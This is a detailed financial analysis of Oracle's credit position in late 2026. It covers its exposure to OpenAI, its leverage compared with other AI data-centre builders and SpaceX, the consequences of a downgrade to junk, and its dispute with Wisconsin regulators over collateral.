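OpenAI's suppliers could help it pay. In July, *Nvidia Backs $250 Billion OpenAI Financing Report* (Reed, 2026) described reported talks about a $250 billion backstop, under which Nvidia would support OpenAI's obligations if necessary. Oracle's shares rose 1.4% overnight. The talks give Oracle no claim on Nvidia, but Nvidia has good reasons to keep OpenAI solvent because it owns part of the company and sells the chips that OpenAI uses.

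### How trouble at OpenAI would reach Oracle

S&P described how OpenAI's funding could affect Oracle's credit. OpenAI can raise money only while investors remain enthusiastic about AI and OpenAI's models remain among the best. If it lost investors' support, it would struggle to pay for all the capacity it had ordered.

If OpenAI ran short of cash, it might try to renegotiate before it stopped paying. Customers in that position usually ask for more time, a lower price or a smaller order, and Oracle might agree because an empty data centre would earn nothing. A compromise would avoid a default but still reduce Oracle's revenue.

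Oracle would still owe its landlords the full rent. If half of its $288 billion of lease commitments are for OpenAI, the rent on those sites averages about $8.5 billion a year over 17 years. Oracle would also have to service the debt that paid for the chips. It would then look for new tenants, who would probably pay less if OpenAI's problems were part of a wider slump.

Oracle's rating could suffer long before it had trouble paying its debts. S&P's forecasts appear to include debt of about $275 billion in 2028, or 4.4 times EBITDA, which implies EBITDA of about $62.5 billion. The table assumes that OpenAI is due to provide $48 billion of Oracle's revenue that year. It shows what would happen if Oracle collected only part of that, from OpenAI or replacement customers, while its costs and debt stayed the same.

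| Share of the $48 billion that Oracle collects | EBITDA | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $62.5 billion | 4.4 |
| 90% | $57.7 billion | 4.8 |
| 80% | $52.9 billion | 5.2 |
| 50% | $38.5 billion | 7.1 |

A loss of 3% would raise leverage to 4.5, S&P's limit for BBB-. The calculation is rough. Oracle could save some electricity at idle sites or cancel equipment orders, but its debt would also rise because less cash would come in. To give OpenAI a lasting 10% discount and keep leverage within the limit, Oracle would have to cut costs or sell more shares.

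### Who else could use the capacity

The best argument against this scenario is that other customers want computing power, as Oracle's new contracts and rising resale prices in the August quarter showed. If OpenAI gave up a site while demand was that strong, Oracle might fill it quickly and even earn more.

Whether Oracle could find another tenant would depend largely on why OpenAI failed. If OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more chips to serve them, and Oracle would have chips ready. Anthropic has recently raised enough money to be a credible tenant. If businesses and consumers instead spent less on AI, few companies would want the space. OpenAI's other suppliers would also be looking for new tenants.

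By the autumn of 2026 there were signs of both. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in value, which suggests demand might move between developers instead of disappearing. But around the start of December, a headline in The Information referred to unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. Oracle's higher resale prices were from September, so they may already be too optimistic.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told Samsung executives on 31 October that "there has been double counting of demand" and that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving major growth, according to a report in Korea's Financial News cited by Dubitsky. The remarks come second-hand from a private meeting, and it isn't clear what Altman meant by "double counting". He may have meant that several suppliers were planning for the same future orders. Oracle's contract with OpenAI could still be genuine,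 but if only two companies account for most of the growth, Oracle would have just one obvious replacement for OpenAI.

Oracle would also face new competitors. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, two of the companies most able to take over a large site. Anthropic can leave SpaceX at short notice, so it could move to Oracle, but it could also demand a low price from both. If Meta, an Oracle customer, began renting out capacity too, Oracle could lose some of Meta's business and have to compete with Meta for tenants.

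Oracle cannot serve some other potential customers for political reasons. In early November, dpa-AFX's *Oracle Reportedly Cancels $7 Bln Chip Leasing Deal With Tencent* (2026) reported that Oracle had ended its agreement with Tencent, a Chinese technology company, after pressure from the Trump administration. The deal was much smaller than OpenAI's contract, but Chinese companies are among the few outside the United States that might want large amounts of AI capacity.

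OpenAI also has a strong reason to keep paying, because it cannot serve its customers or train new models without computing power. It would probably cut other expenses first. But OpenAI buys from several suppliers, which weakens Oracle's protection. If OpenAI needed less capacity, it could keep the cheapest sites, or those with the strictest contracts, and try to renegotiate the rest.

### Oracle's statement of 20 November

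Oracle tried to settle doubts about the contract on Friday 20 November by announcing that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" after its November fundraising. It posted the statement on X at 4:01 p.m. New York time, one minute after the stock market closed, according to Dina (2026), *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

Oracle's shares had fallen 8.48% that day to $101.19. 金融界's *AI融资压力缓解的信号! 甲骨文重磅官宣OpenAI大单履约资金落实，盘后股价强劲反弹* (2026) shows that the fall was part of a wider sell-off, in which Nvidia lost about 14% and the Nasdaq Composite index 5.28%. After the statement, Oracle's shares rose by up to about 3.5%.

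The sell-off may have affected the timing, but Oracle's wording suggests a more specific cause. Oracle warned that "any media reports that will come out" to the contrary would be wrong, so it seems to have expected an unfavourable article, which it did not identify. It also said that private discussions with vendors were "just additional options" and that its ability to deliver did not depend on them. Most likely, journalists had asked Oracle about talks on further credit from its suppliers, and it wanted to answer before they published.

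In the statement, Oracle says it has the money to build and equip the sites that will provide the computing power OpenAI has ordered. This reduces the risk that Oracle will run out of money during construction, miss its delivery dates and give OpenAI a reason to withhold payment, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI will be able to pay once the sites open.

The funding could even increase Oracle's exposure, because each data centre Oracle completes for OpenAI adds to the rent and equipment costs it must recover from the same customer. If OpenAI owed the contract's average of $60 billion in fiscal 2029 and paid only half, the $30 billion shortfall would roughly equal Oracle's free cash flow target for that year.

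## How Oracle differs from other builders of AI data centres

By the autumn of 2026, Oracle was no longer the only large builder of AI data centres spending more cash than its business produced. But it still had far more debt relative to its earnings than its main rivals, and it could use far fewer spare computers in its own business. The table compares Oracle with the five other companies that S&P counts among the six largest hyperscalers.

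| Company | S&P rating | Leverage | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure | Five-year CDS (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | BBB- (July 2026) | 4.3 (May 2026) | -$5.4 billion (quarter to August 2026) | $90 billion to $95 billion (fiscal 2027 plan) | 377 (25 November 2026) |
| SpaceX | BBB (June 2026) | Near zero after deducting cash (June 2026) | Negative (June 2026) | $18.4 billion (first quarter as a listed company) | 296 (25 November 2026) |
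| Meta | AA- (mid-2026) | Below 1 (August 2026) | Negative (October 2026) | Up to $145 billion (2026 plan) | About 80 (August 2026) |
| Amazon | AA (mid-2026) | Below 1 (August 2026) | Forecast negative for 2026 | About $220 billion (2026 plan) | About 80 (August 2026) |
| Alphabet | AA+ (mid-2026) | Below 1 (August 2026) | Negative (October 2026) | Up to $205 billion (2026 plan) | About 80 (August 2026) |
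| Microsoft | AAA (mid-2026) | Below 1 (August 2026) | Forecast negative for 2026 | About $170 billion (2026 plan) | About 80 (August 2026) |

The ratings of the four largest companies come from The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026), published shortly before Oracle's downgrade. Ranganathan gave a single swap price for Oracle's peers, so the table cannot rank those four by price. In October, Fortune reported their spending plans, and The Next Web reported that Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow.

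Oracle would become junk after a cut of one notch and SpaceX after two. Meta would have to fall seven notches, and Microsoft ten.

Oracle plans to spend less than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, but much more relative to its revenue. The DESK reported that S&P expected the five companies to spend a combined 38% of their 2026 revenue on capital expenditure. Oracle plans to spend roughly all of its fiscal 2027 revenue, although customers will pay for some of the equipment.

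### Negative cash flow across the industry

In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America expected Oracle to have negative free cash flow until 2029, unlike the other four AI hyperscalers, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The bank forecast that the five companies' capital expenditure would reach $632 billion in 2029, well below their expected operating cash flow of $1.1 trillion. Less than a year later, the other four were planning to spend about $740 billion in 2026, more than the bank had forecast for all five in 2029.

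S&P Global Ratings took a very different view in a study published on 27 August 2026, projecting negative free operating cash flow at all six companies in both 2026 and 2027 and no recovery until 2029. It also expected their combined capital expenditure to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027. That figure is almost certainly for a single year, because S&P had already expected five of the six to spend about $750 billion in 2026, and two years at that rate would exceed $1.3 trillion without any growth.

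A few months earlier, S&P had expected the five companies' spending to reach $1 trillion only in 2029. Adding SpaceX explains little of the increase, since it was spending at a rate of about $73 billion a year. S&P had also expected the hyperscalers to start recovering in 2027 or 2028. It had therefore underestimated spending across the industry as well as at Oracle.

Moody's wrote in February that among companies building AI infrastructure, "none are as leveraged or cash flow negative as Oracle". Oracle is still the most leveraged, but negative cash flow no longer sets it apart so clearly. Alphabet now has negative cash flow too and is rated AA+, which suggests that negative cash flow alone is not enough to make a company junk.

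The study also suggests that Oracle's recovery is tied to that of other builders. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate and capital expenditure will grow more slowly from 2028. Oracle's rating depends on much the same timetable. If AI revenue disappoints across the industry, Oracle will probably miss its target for fiscal 2029 just as its rivals are cutting spending and have spare capacity to sell.

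FactSet (2026) reported that all five established hyperscalers were turning to debt, share sales and large leases as their spending outran their cash flow. American hyperscalers sold $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in the whole of 2025, according to S&P figures published in The DESK. Oracle's February bond sale made up just over a fifth of the quarter's total. Alphabet also raised $85 billion from shareholders, according to PPC Land, more than twice what Oracle raised from share sales in 2026. Oracle therefore has to compete for investors' money with stronger borrowers that seldom needed outside funding before.

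### What the others can do with spare computers

S&P's first reason for treating Oracle differently is that Oracle builds mainly for outside customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power, but they have large businesses of their own that need it.

Their advantage is that they can buy fewer servers if a customer leaves. Suppose Larkfield has a rival that also rents out servers, and that buys another $600 million of servers every year for its own search engine. If a customer stops renting $600 million of servers, the rival can use them for the search engine and skip that year's purchase. It loses the customer's payments but saves up to $600 million in cash. Larkfield has no search engine, so it must find another customer or leave the servers idle.

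This protection is limited. The abandoned servers may be too old or unsuitable for the search engine, and the rival saves nothing if it had already planned to stop buying servers. A slump in AI could also reduce the rival's own need for computers. The Decoder reported that S&P believes OpenAI's failure would seriously weaken even the balance sheets of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

One advantage of building for outside customers is that they sign contracts. Oracle has hundreds of billions of dollars of promised revenue to set against its costs. Meta builds mostly for its own products, so nobody will owe it rent if they earn too little. Meta's better rating reflects its advertising profits and low debt, and does not mean that its data centres are a safer investment than Oracle's.

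### Room to borrow

S&P's other reason is that most of Oracle's competitors could outspend it and survive a downturn more easily. In December 2025, Bank of America expected the five companies to end the year with $433 billion of debt and $577 billion of operating cash flow for the year. Oracle accounted for about a quarter of the debt but, going by its fiscal 2025 accounts, only about 4% of the cash flow.

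| | Debt | Operating cash flow | Debt divided by cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $108 billion | $21 billion | 5.2 |
| The other four | about $325 billion | about $556 billion | 0.6 |

The other four would have to borrow another $1.6 trillion to raise their ratio to 3.5. That would pay for more than two years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, even if their operations generated no cash. If their existing businesses stay profitable, three years of negative cash flow would weaken them but not bring them near Oracle's position.

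Their financial commitments reduce this room. KBRA's *AI Credit* (2026) examined the five companies together with the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and found that their contractual commitments and the most they might have to pay under guarantees had grown from $575 billion at the end of 2024 to about $3.2 trillion. That total includes rent, chip orders and other commitments, some of which the companies may be able to cancel, so it is not a measure of debt. Six of the seven still had leverage below 1.5 with leases included, and the exception is almost certainly Oracle.

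The size of a company's lease commitments matters less than its ability to pay them. Microsoft has committed to pay more rent on future leases than Oracle has, yet S&P rates it AAA.

S&P expected Alphabet and Microsoft to absorb the spending most easily and saw a more pronounced loss of financial flexibility at Amazon and Meta. It warned that ratings could be at risk if cash flow did not improve as expected. For these four companies, the more immediate risk is a downgrade within investment grade rather than to junk. In August, S&P added that joint ventures, separate financing companies and guarantees were making the companies' credit harder to analyse.

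### SpaceX, the other outlier

SpaceX is Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which also owns his AI business, xAI. In July, S&P named it alongside Oracle as an outlier for investment grade. SpaceX had listed its shares on 12 June 2026, raising about $85.7 billion in what Euronews (2026) called the largest initial public offering in history. Six days later it received its first ratings from the three main agencies, all with stable outlooks.

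| Agency | SpaceX, June 2026 | Oracle, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB | BBB- |
| Moody's | Baa1 | Baa2 |
| Fitch | BBB+ | BBB |

All three agencies therefore rate SpaceX exactly one notch above Oracle, although they disagree about the level of each.

SpaceX's older businesses support its rating, just as Oracle's software business supports Oracle's. SpaceX dominates the market for launching satellites, and its Starlink network sells internet access by subscription. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *SpaceX獲標普穆迪惠譽投資級評級*, Moody's also cited SpaceX's strategic importance to the American government, since it is the main launch provider for NASA and the Defense Department. Fitch considered it almost impossible for new launch companies to overcome the barriers they face over the period its rating covers. S&P weighed these strengths and a moderately conservative financial policy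 against SpaceX's huge need for capital and its weaker position in AI.

S&P's cash forecasts for SpaceX are no better than its forecasts for Oracle. It expected SpaceX to have negative cash flow until 2030, a year later than the deadline it has set for Oracle, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). It also expected SpaceX's debt to climb from close to zero, after adjusting for cash and leases, to $132 billion in 2028.

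Eastmoney's *标普授予SpaceX“BBB”信用评级* (2026) reported that S&P expected SpaceX's leverage to peak at only 1.2 times EBITDA in 2028, which sets it apart from Oracle. If that ratio uses the $132 billion of debt, S&P was forecasting EBITDA of about $110 billion that year. This is an extraordinary forecast, because it is almost twice SpaceX's current annual revenue of about $58 billion, based on $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, S&P's forecast for Oracle implies that EBITDA will roughly double from its fiscal 2026 level.

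However, SpaceX can miss its forecast by much more than Oracle, whose margin for error is about 2%. If SpaceX's EBITDA in 2028 were only half of the forecast $110 billion, its leverage would be 2.4, or 3.4 if it also had to borrow the missing $55 billion.

SpaceX also started with a far stronger balance sheet. Duprey reported that SpaceX had $93.5 billion of cash and $65.5 billion of total liabilities in its first quarter as a listed company, so it could have paid everything it owed and kept $28 billion. Oracle had $36.4 billion of cash and $236.1 billion of liabilities at the end of August. SpaceX can sell shares more easily too. Raising $20 billion would have required new shares worth about 1% of SpaceX's market value of around $2 trillion in late June, compared with about 6% of Oracle's market value at its 20 November share price.

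SpaceX's growth since June has supported the optimists. According to Scott, its AI revenue in the third quarter was $7.6 billion, up 830% on a year earlier, and its net profit was $4.4 billion. But more than half of SpaceX's revenue now comes from AI, the business in which S&P considered it weak.

Some investors thought the agencies had been generous from the start. Sal Naro of Coherence Credit Strategies told Bloomberg that they were giving SpaceX "a lot of leeway" for events that hadn't happened yet. Koharki makes the same complaint about Oracle. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson was more positive because he expected much of the near-term spending to pay off quickly. He thought SpaceX could earn upgrades if Musk achieved 75% of his aims.

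### How SpaceX's debt trades

SpaceX's first bond sale, of up to $25 billion, drew $89 billion in orders in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*). The banks offered the longest bonds at about 200 basis points above government yields. Oracle's bond due in 2052 had a spread of 209 basis points earlier that month, when S&P rated both companies BBB, so investors were treating them much alike.

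By October SpaceX was paying up to 8.75% on $40 billion of private loans, compared with 6.65% on the most expensive part of its first bond sale (Hoffman, 2026). Hoffman's title, *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt*, attributes the whole difference to fears about AI, which probably overstates their effect. Private lenders usually charge more because they cannot easily sell their loans, and these loans may also differ from the bonds in length and collateral. Oracle paid 8.65% on its 20-year notes a few days later.

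The loans probably finance a GPU lease of the same size, which SpaceX agreed to that month. *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Fitch kept SpaceX's rating unchanged after the lease. The lease will still use up some of the financial headroom that made SpaceX look much safer than Oracle in June.

The price of SpaceX's credit default swaps on 25 November implies a 22% chance of default within five years, compared with 27% for Oracle, though both figures are probably too high. Investors clearly did not think SpaceX's cash made it as safe a borrower as Microsoft or Alphabet.

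CoreWeave, which has no large older business to support it, is a more extreme case. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported on 15 October that CoreWeave owed nearly $50 billion and that its 2032 bonds had fallen to 77 cents on the dollar. Credit default swaps cost the most for CoreWeave, followed by Oracle, SpaceX and then the four largest companies. This order fits S&P's emphasis on outside customers and financial strength.

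According to the same report, Oracle's swap price rose by 26 basis points overnight to 288, a record in S&P Global Market Intelligence's data, although 金融界 had given a higher price earlier that month. The report also gave record prices for swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, though these were much lower than Oracle's.

The price of Oracle's credit default swaps may exaggerate how much riskier its debt is than that of the other builders. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) described the swaps as traders' preferred protection against a collapse of the AI boom, so part of their price reflects risks that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta share.

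## What a fall to junk would do to Oracle

One more cut by S&P would lower its rating of Oracle to junk, but the main bond indices would still count Oracle's bonds as investment grade. These indices combine the ratings of all three agencies, and both Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle two notches above junk.

### How many downgrades it would take

Bloomberg's index of American corporate bonds, which many funds follow, uses the middle of the three ratings. For Oracle, that was BBB in November 2026. If S&P alone cut Oracle, even by several notches, the middle rating would not change. Indices from ICE, the exchange company, instead use the average of the three ratings, rounded to the nearest notch.

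| S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Further notches lost | Bloomberg (middle) | ICE (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB- | Baa2 | BBB | 0 (November 2026) | BBB | BBB |
| BB+ | Baa2 | BBB | 1 | BBB | BBB- |
| BB+ | Baa3 | BBB- | 3 | BBB- | BBB- |
| BB+ | Ba1 | BBB | 3 | BB+ (junk) | BBB- |
| BB+ | Ba1 | BBB- | 4 | BB+ (junk) | BB+ (junk) |

Bloomberg would drop Oracle from its investment-grade index if S&P cut the company's rating by one more notch and either Moody's or Fitch cut it by two. ICE would drop it after four more notches in total, from any combination of the three agencies. Oracle's bonds could therefore be junk in one index and investment grade in the other.

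A company's bonds can stay in an investment-grade index until a second agency cuts it to junk. Ford's stayed in Bloomberg's index after Moody's cut the company to junk in 2019, and left only when S&P did the same six months later.

Banks, landlords and other funds do not have to follow index rules. They may base their contracts on S&P's rating alone, or on the lowest of the three ratings, so Oracle could still lose some lenders after a single cut by S&P.

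### Who would have to sell

Oracle would leave Bloomberg's index at a month-end, and funds that copy the index would have to sell soon afterwards. Managers who choose their own bonds usually have more freedom. Many may keep a bond for some months after a downgrade, or hold a small share of junk permanently.

Insurers, which own a large part of the corporate bond market, would face pressure to sell but would not always have to. American insurance regulators also use the middle rating when three agencies rate a bond. For every $100 million of bonds, a life insurer must hold basic capital of about $2.2 million if they are rated BBB-, $3.2 million at BB+ and $4.5 million at BB. An insurer with plenty of capital could wait, while a weaker one might sell.

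The size of Oracle's debt would make the sales unusually difficult. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index. By comparison, about $42 billion of American corporate bonds fell to junk between January and early November 2025, and $6 billion in all of 2024, according to Barclays figures in Bloomberg Law's *More Bonds Are Being Cut to Junk* (2025). Ford had about $36 billion of bonds when S&P cut it to junk in 2020. The closest American precedent is General Motors, which had about $290 billion of debt when S&P cut it to junk in May 2005, though its car-finance arm owed most of that.

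The American junk bond market was worth roughly $1.4 trillion in 2025. If Oracle's $117 billion of bonds were added, they would make up almost 8% of the enlarged market. Many junk bond funds put no more than about 2% of their money into any one company, and some junk indices apply the same limit. If every holder in the enlarged market followed that rule, they could own about $30 billion of Oracle's bonds, or a quarter of them. Investment-grade funds and insurers would have to keep most of the rest, or sell to hedge funds and other buyers who would expect a low price.

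### How far prices fall and recover

Researchers disagree about how much forced selling lowers the price of a fallen angel's bonds. A downgrade often follows bad news about the company, which would lower the bonds' price anyway.

Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad studied American insurers' bond trades from 2001 to 2005 in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2011). Insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell downgraded bonds. The bonds most exposed to such selling fell in price and later recovered, which suggests the sellers had pushed them below what they were worth. The effect was larger when insurers were in trouble and other buyers were short of money.

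However, Brent Ambrose, Kelly Cai and Jean Helwege found little sign in *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* (2012) that forced selling alone had lowered bond prices. They looked at how the companies' shares reacted to try to separate the effect of forced selling from that of bad news.

In 2005 Lehman Brothers, which then ran Bloomberg's index, announced that it would begin counting Fitch's ratings. The change moved some bonds from junk to investment grade. It provides a cleaner test of how the label affects prices, because no agency had changed its opinion of the bonds. Zhihua Chen and colleagues found in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation* (2014) that these bonds rose in price. The investment-grade label therefore has some value of its own, which Oracle's bonds would probably lose if they left the index.

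Oracle's bonds might not fall much further on the day of the downgrade, because they already offer yields typical of junk and some holders will have sold in advance. But the studies mostly cover much smaller companies, whose bonds junk investors could absorb easily. Oracle's size and the likelihood that the downgrade would come during a wider slump in AI suggest a larger fall and a slower recovery. A temporary fall would hurt investors who had to sell, but it would hurt Oracle mainly if the company needed to borrow before prices recovered.

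### The direct cost in interest

Oracle's existing bonds pay fixed coupons, which rise after a downgrade only if a bond's terms include a step-up clause. Oracle's *Annual report 10-K* (2026) warned that a downgrade could raise the interest on "certain outstanding or future debt", but did not identify the debts. A typical step-up clause adds a quarter of a percentage point to the coupon for each notch below investment grade at each of two agencies. Even if all $117 billion of the bonds had one, a BB+ rating from both agencies would add only about $0.6 billion a year to Oracle's interest costs.

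Oracle also has a $10 billion revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow from banks and repay as needed. Ranganathan reported that the interest rate is explicitly tied to Oracle's credit rating. If Oracle drew the full $10 billion and the rate rose by half a percentage point, it would pay another $50 million a year in interest.

New borrowing would cost more too. One extra percentage point on $10 billion of new debt would add $100 million a year in interest, about 0.24% of the $42 billion cash deficit that S&P forecast for fiscal 2027. Even on all of Oracle's roughly $135 billion of debt, an extra point would cost $1.35 billion a year, less than a quarter of what it pays in dividends. The increase might be less than a point, because investors already charge Oracle much more than a typical BBB borrower.

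### Losing access to money

A larger danger is that Oracle could not raise enough money at a reasonable price. It sold $43 billion of bonds in fiscal 2026. Junk-bond funds that already held as many Oracle bonds as their 2% limits allow could not buy more. Oracle says it has finished raising money for its current expansion, but it will have to refinance bonds as they mature, and it would need more money if its costs rose or OpenAI paid late.

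Oracle would probably lose the ability to borrow by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. Paper rated A-3 is already hard to sell because money-market funds, the main buyers, hold almost only higher-rated paper. So far only S&P has given Oracle a rating that low. S&P normally gives a company with a long-term rating of BB+ a short-term rating of B, which is below investment grade, and few investors buy paper with that rating. Oracle could draw on its revolving credit instead, but that would leave it with less in reserve.

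Suppliers could also become more cautious. Oracle's guidance implies that it will buy $20 billion to $22 billion of equipment a quarter for the rest of fiscal 2027. If its suppliers all wanted payment a month earlier, Oracle would need roughly $7 billion of extra cash almost at once. By comparison, an extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt would cost it $100 million a year. Suppliers that depend on Oracle's orders would have good reason not to demand such early payment, but the vendor financing in its November plan depends on suppliers extending more credit.

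Customers who pay Oracle in advance for computing power also take a risk, because if Oracle failed, they might wait years to recover part of their money. A junk rating could lead them to demand security or pay later, and Oracle's spending plans depend on their prepayments. Oracle also warned in its annual report that a downgrade could make it ineligible for contracts with certain customers and require it to provide more collateral under some agreements.

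These reactions could reinforce one another, because each would use up cash and weaken Oracle's credit further. But companies do survive with junk ratings. Ford kept borrowing after its downgrade in 2020, and S&P restored its investment-grade rating in 2023. Unlike Ford in those years, Oracle has to triple its revenue to cover data-centre rents.

### The Michigan bonds and future landlords

The effect on landlords is clearest in Saline Township, Michigan, where the developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone are building a 974-megawatt campus for Oracle. Their company, RD Michigan Property Owner I, sold $14 billion of bonds to pay for it. The bonds carry a 7.5% coupon and mature in 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on the sale.

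An Oracle subsidiary has leased the whole campus, and Oracle guarantees the rent. KBRA (2026) rated the bonds BBB but said it could downgrade them if the tenant's credit weakened. KBRA forecast that the landlord's income would exceed its debt payments by an average of only 14%.

A downgrade of these bonds would not raise Oracle's rent, because the landlord has already borrowed at a fixed rate. The investors who own the bonds would bear the loss. The downgrade would affect Oracle's next lease, because the developer would have to pay lenders more. Each extra percentage point of interest on a $14 billion project costs $140 million in the first year, and a developer with a similar cushion would try to pass most of that on through the rent.

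Oracle may find it hard to get out of leases it has already agreed to. KBRA praised the Michigan terms because they give Oracle few rights to end the leases, and none if the buildings are late. The rent also starts on a fixed date. These terms reassure the landlord's lenders and helped finance the campus, but they give Oracle less protection than an ordinary tenant would have if construction ran far behind schedule.

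### Oracle's dispute with Wisconsin's regulator

A Wisconsin regulator has already demanded billions of dollars of security because of Oracle's credit rating. The dispute began before S&P's downgrade and concerns the $15 billion Lighthouse campus in Port Washington, which Oracle is developing with OpenAI and the data-centre company Vantage.

The campus will need 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity in its first phase, roughly as much as a million Wisconsin homes need. We Energies, the local utility, is supposed to supply it by late 2027, which requires new power plants. If a data centre closed before it had paid for them, the utility's other customers might have to cover the rest of the cost.

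We Energies proposed a special tariff for very large customers in March 2025. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin approved it on 24 April 2026 after making it stricter. The commission's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) lists changes including a minimum term of 15 years and the removal of an option that would have let data centres pay only 75% of the cost of their power plants.

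The commission also tightened the credit rules. We Energies had proposed a threshold in the BBB range and wanted the power to waive the requirements, according to Ziehm in *Port data center operator drops PSC lawsuit*. The commission raised the threshold to A- at S&P or A3 at Moody's and refused to let the utility waive the requirements. A customer with a lower rating must provide cash or a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not. Oracle was rated BBB at the time, two notches below the threshold.

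Oracle said in a sworn statement that the letter of credit would exceed $7 billion and could cost more than $100 million a year (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub*). Some reports confuse the two figures. The $7 billion is the amount Oracle's bank would have to guarantee, and the $100 million is roughly what Oracle would pay each year for the guarantee, or about 1.4% of the amount guaranteed.

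Oracle offered a $700 million letter of credit, a tenth of the requirement (Kaeding, 2026, *Oracle Sues Wisconsin Regulators Over Data Center Financing Rules*). Julia Robin, an Oracle vice president, said the rules were among the strictest she had seen and that only a handful of companies in the world could meet the threshold. In June, We Energies, Vantage and another developer asked the commission to reconsider, and to let Oracle's parent company guarantee the bills of the subsidiary that would run the site.

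The utility argued that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars of value before its creditors lost anything. It added that the power plants would still be useful to other customers if Oracle went bankrupt, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Oracle sues Wisconsin regulators* (2026). The first point was weaker than it sounded because the shareholder value protecting creditors could shrink quickly. Robin's statement put Oracle's market value at almost $600 billion, but by 20 November it had fallen to about $315 billion without Oracle missing a payment. Shareholders had taken the loss first, as the utility said they would.

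The Citizens Utility Board, which represents household and small-business customers, wanted the higher threshold because ratings can change too slowly to be a useful warning. One of its experts pointed out that Enron, the energy company, had an investment-grade rating four days before it filed for bankruptcy. A company running out of cash will also struggle to provide collateral, so the board wanted it in place beforehand.

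Clean Wisconsin (2026), an environmental group, also opposed the request, arguing that state law allows such a tariff only if it does not harm the utility's shareholders or other customers. A guarantee from Oracle's parent company would have cost Oracle little, but would have been worth least if Oracle got into financial trouble, the risk the commission was trying to cover.

Oracle sued the commission in Ozaukee County Circuit Court on 19 June, claiming that the commission had exceeded its authority, lacked sufficient evidence and ignored the harm to Oracle. On 9 July, the day of S&P's downgrade, the commissioners left the request to reconsider off their agenda, and the deadline passed the next day, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026). The commission's lawyers accused Oracle of seeking special terms from the utility without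 regulatory oversight, Wisconsin Watch reported.

On 17 August, Oracle asked the court to dismiss its own lawsuit and gave no reason. This left the A- rule unchallenged (Kiefer, 2026, *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*). Oracle probably judged that it would lose or that a long case would delay the power supply. Two and a half weeks earlier, Scott Lauber, who runs the utility's parent company, had told analysts he was confident Oracle would provide the collateral (WisBusiness, 2026, *WEC Energy Group CEO confident Oracle will meet collateral requirements*). The project has continued, and in October We Energies proposed supplying it with electricity from the Point Beach nuclear plant (Kiefer, 2026, *We Energies strikes deal to power Oracle data center with nuclear energy*).

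A fall to junk would not change what Oracle owes under the Wisconsin rule, and neither did the downgrade to BBB-, because Oracle was already below the threshold. But a bank would probably charge a junk borrower more for the letter of credit, or refuse to issue one that large. Other places may set their threshold at BBB-, Oracle's current rating. Northern States Power, another Wisconsin utility, proposed that minimum in June. Oracle meets it today but would miss it after one more cut if the utility relied on S&P's rating.

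The $7 billion is also large relative to Oracle's liquidity, which Fitch put at more than $37 billion in November. If Oracle had to post security at the same rate per gigawatt of generating capacity for its partnership with OpenAI, which covers more than 5 gigawatts, the total would be about $27 billion. Oracle is unlikely to face the full amount, because most of those sites are in places with different rules. In March, for example, Michigan's regulator declined to revisit its approval of power contracts for Oracle and OpenAI. Still, a few more demands like Wisconsin's would affect Oracle far more than a slightly higher interest rate.

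### How likely a fall is, and when

Morgan Stanley's Lindsay Tyler sees junk status as a medium-term risk, and events since the summer of 2026 support that view, because no second agency had followed S&P's downgrade by early December. If Moody's cut Oracle to Baa3, a further one-notch cut by both Moody's and S&P would remove it from Bloomberg's index.

In a typical year, fewer than one in ten companies rated BBB- fall to junk. Oracle's risk of being cut to junk by S&P is probably higher than that, because its projected leverage peak is only 0.1 below S&P's limit and its cash flow depends heavily on one customer. The stable outlook is evidence against a higher risk, though S&P has been wrong about Oracle's spending before.

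Oracle is less likely to leave Bloomberg's index in the next year, because two agencies would have to rate it junk and at least one of them would have to cut its rating by two notches. Agencies usually cut one notch at a time and then wait for more evidence. The risk would therefore be greatest from 2027 to 2029, when S&P expects leverage to peak and Oracle has to show that its data centres produce cash. A failure at OpenAI could lead all three agencies to downgrade Oracle much faster.

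### How Oracle could avoid it

Oracle can still do several things to protect its rating. The table shows how much three of them would reduce leverage if EBITDA were $40 billion.

| Measure | Money saved or raised | Reduction in leverage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell more ordinary shares | $10 billion | 0.25 | About 99 million new shares at the 20 November price of $101.19 |
| Suspend the dividend for two years | About $12 billion | 0.3 | Shareholders lose income, and the share price would probably fall |
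| Postpone equipment purchases | $10 billion | 0.25 at first | Less revenue later, and possible penalties for late delivery |

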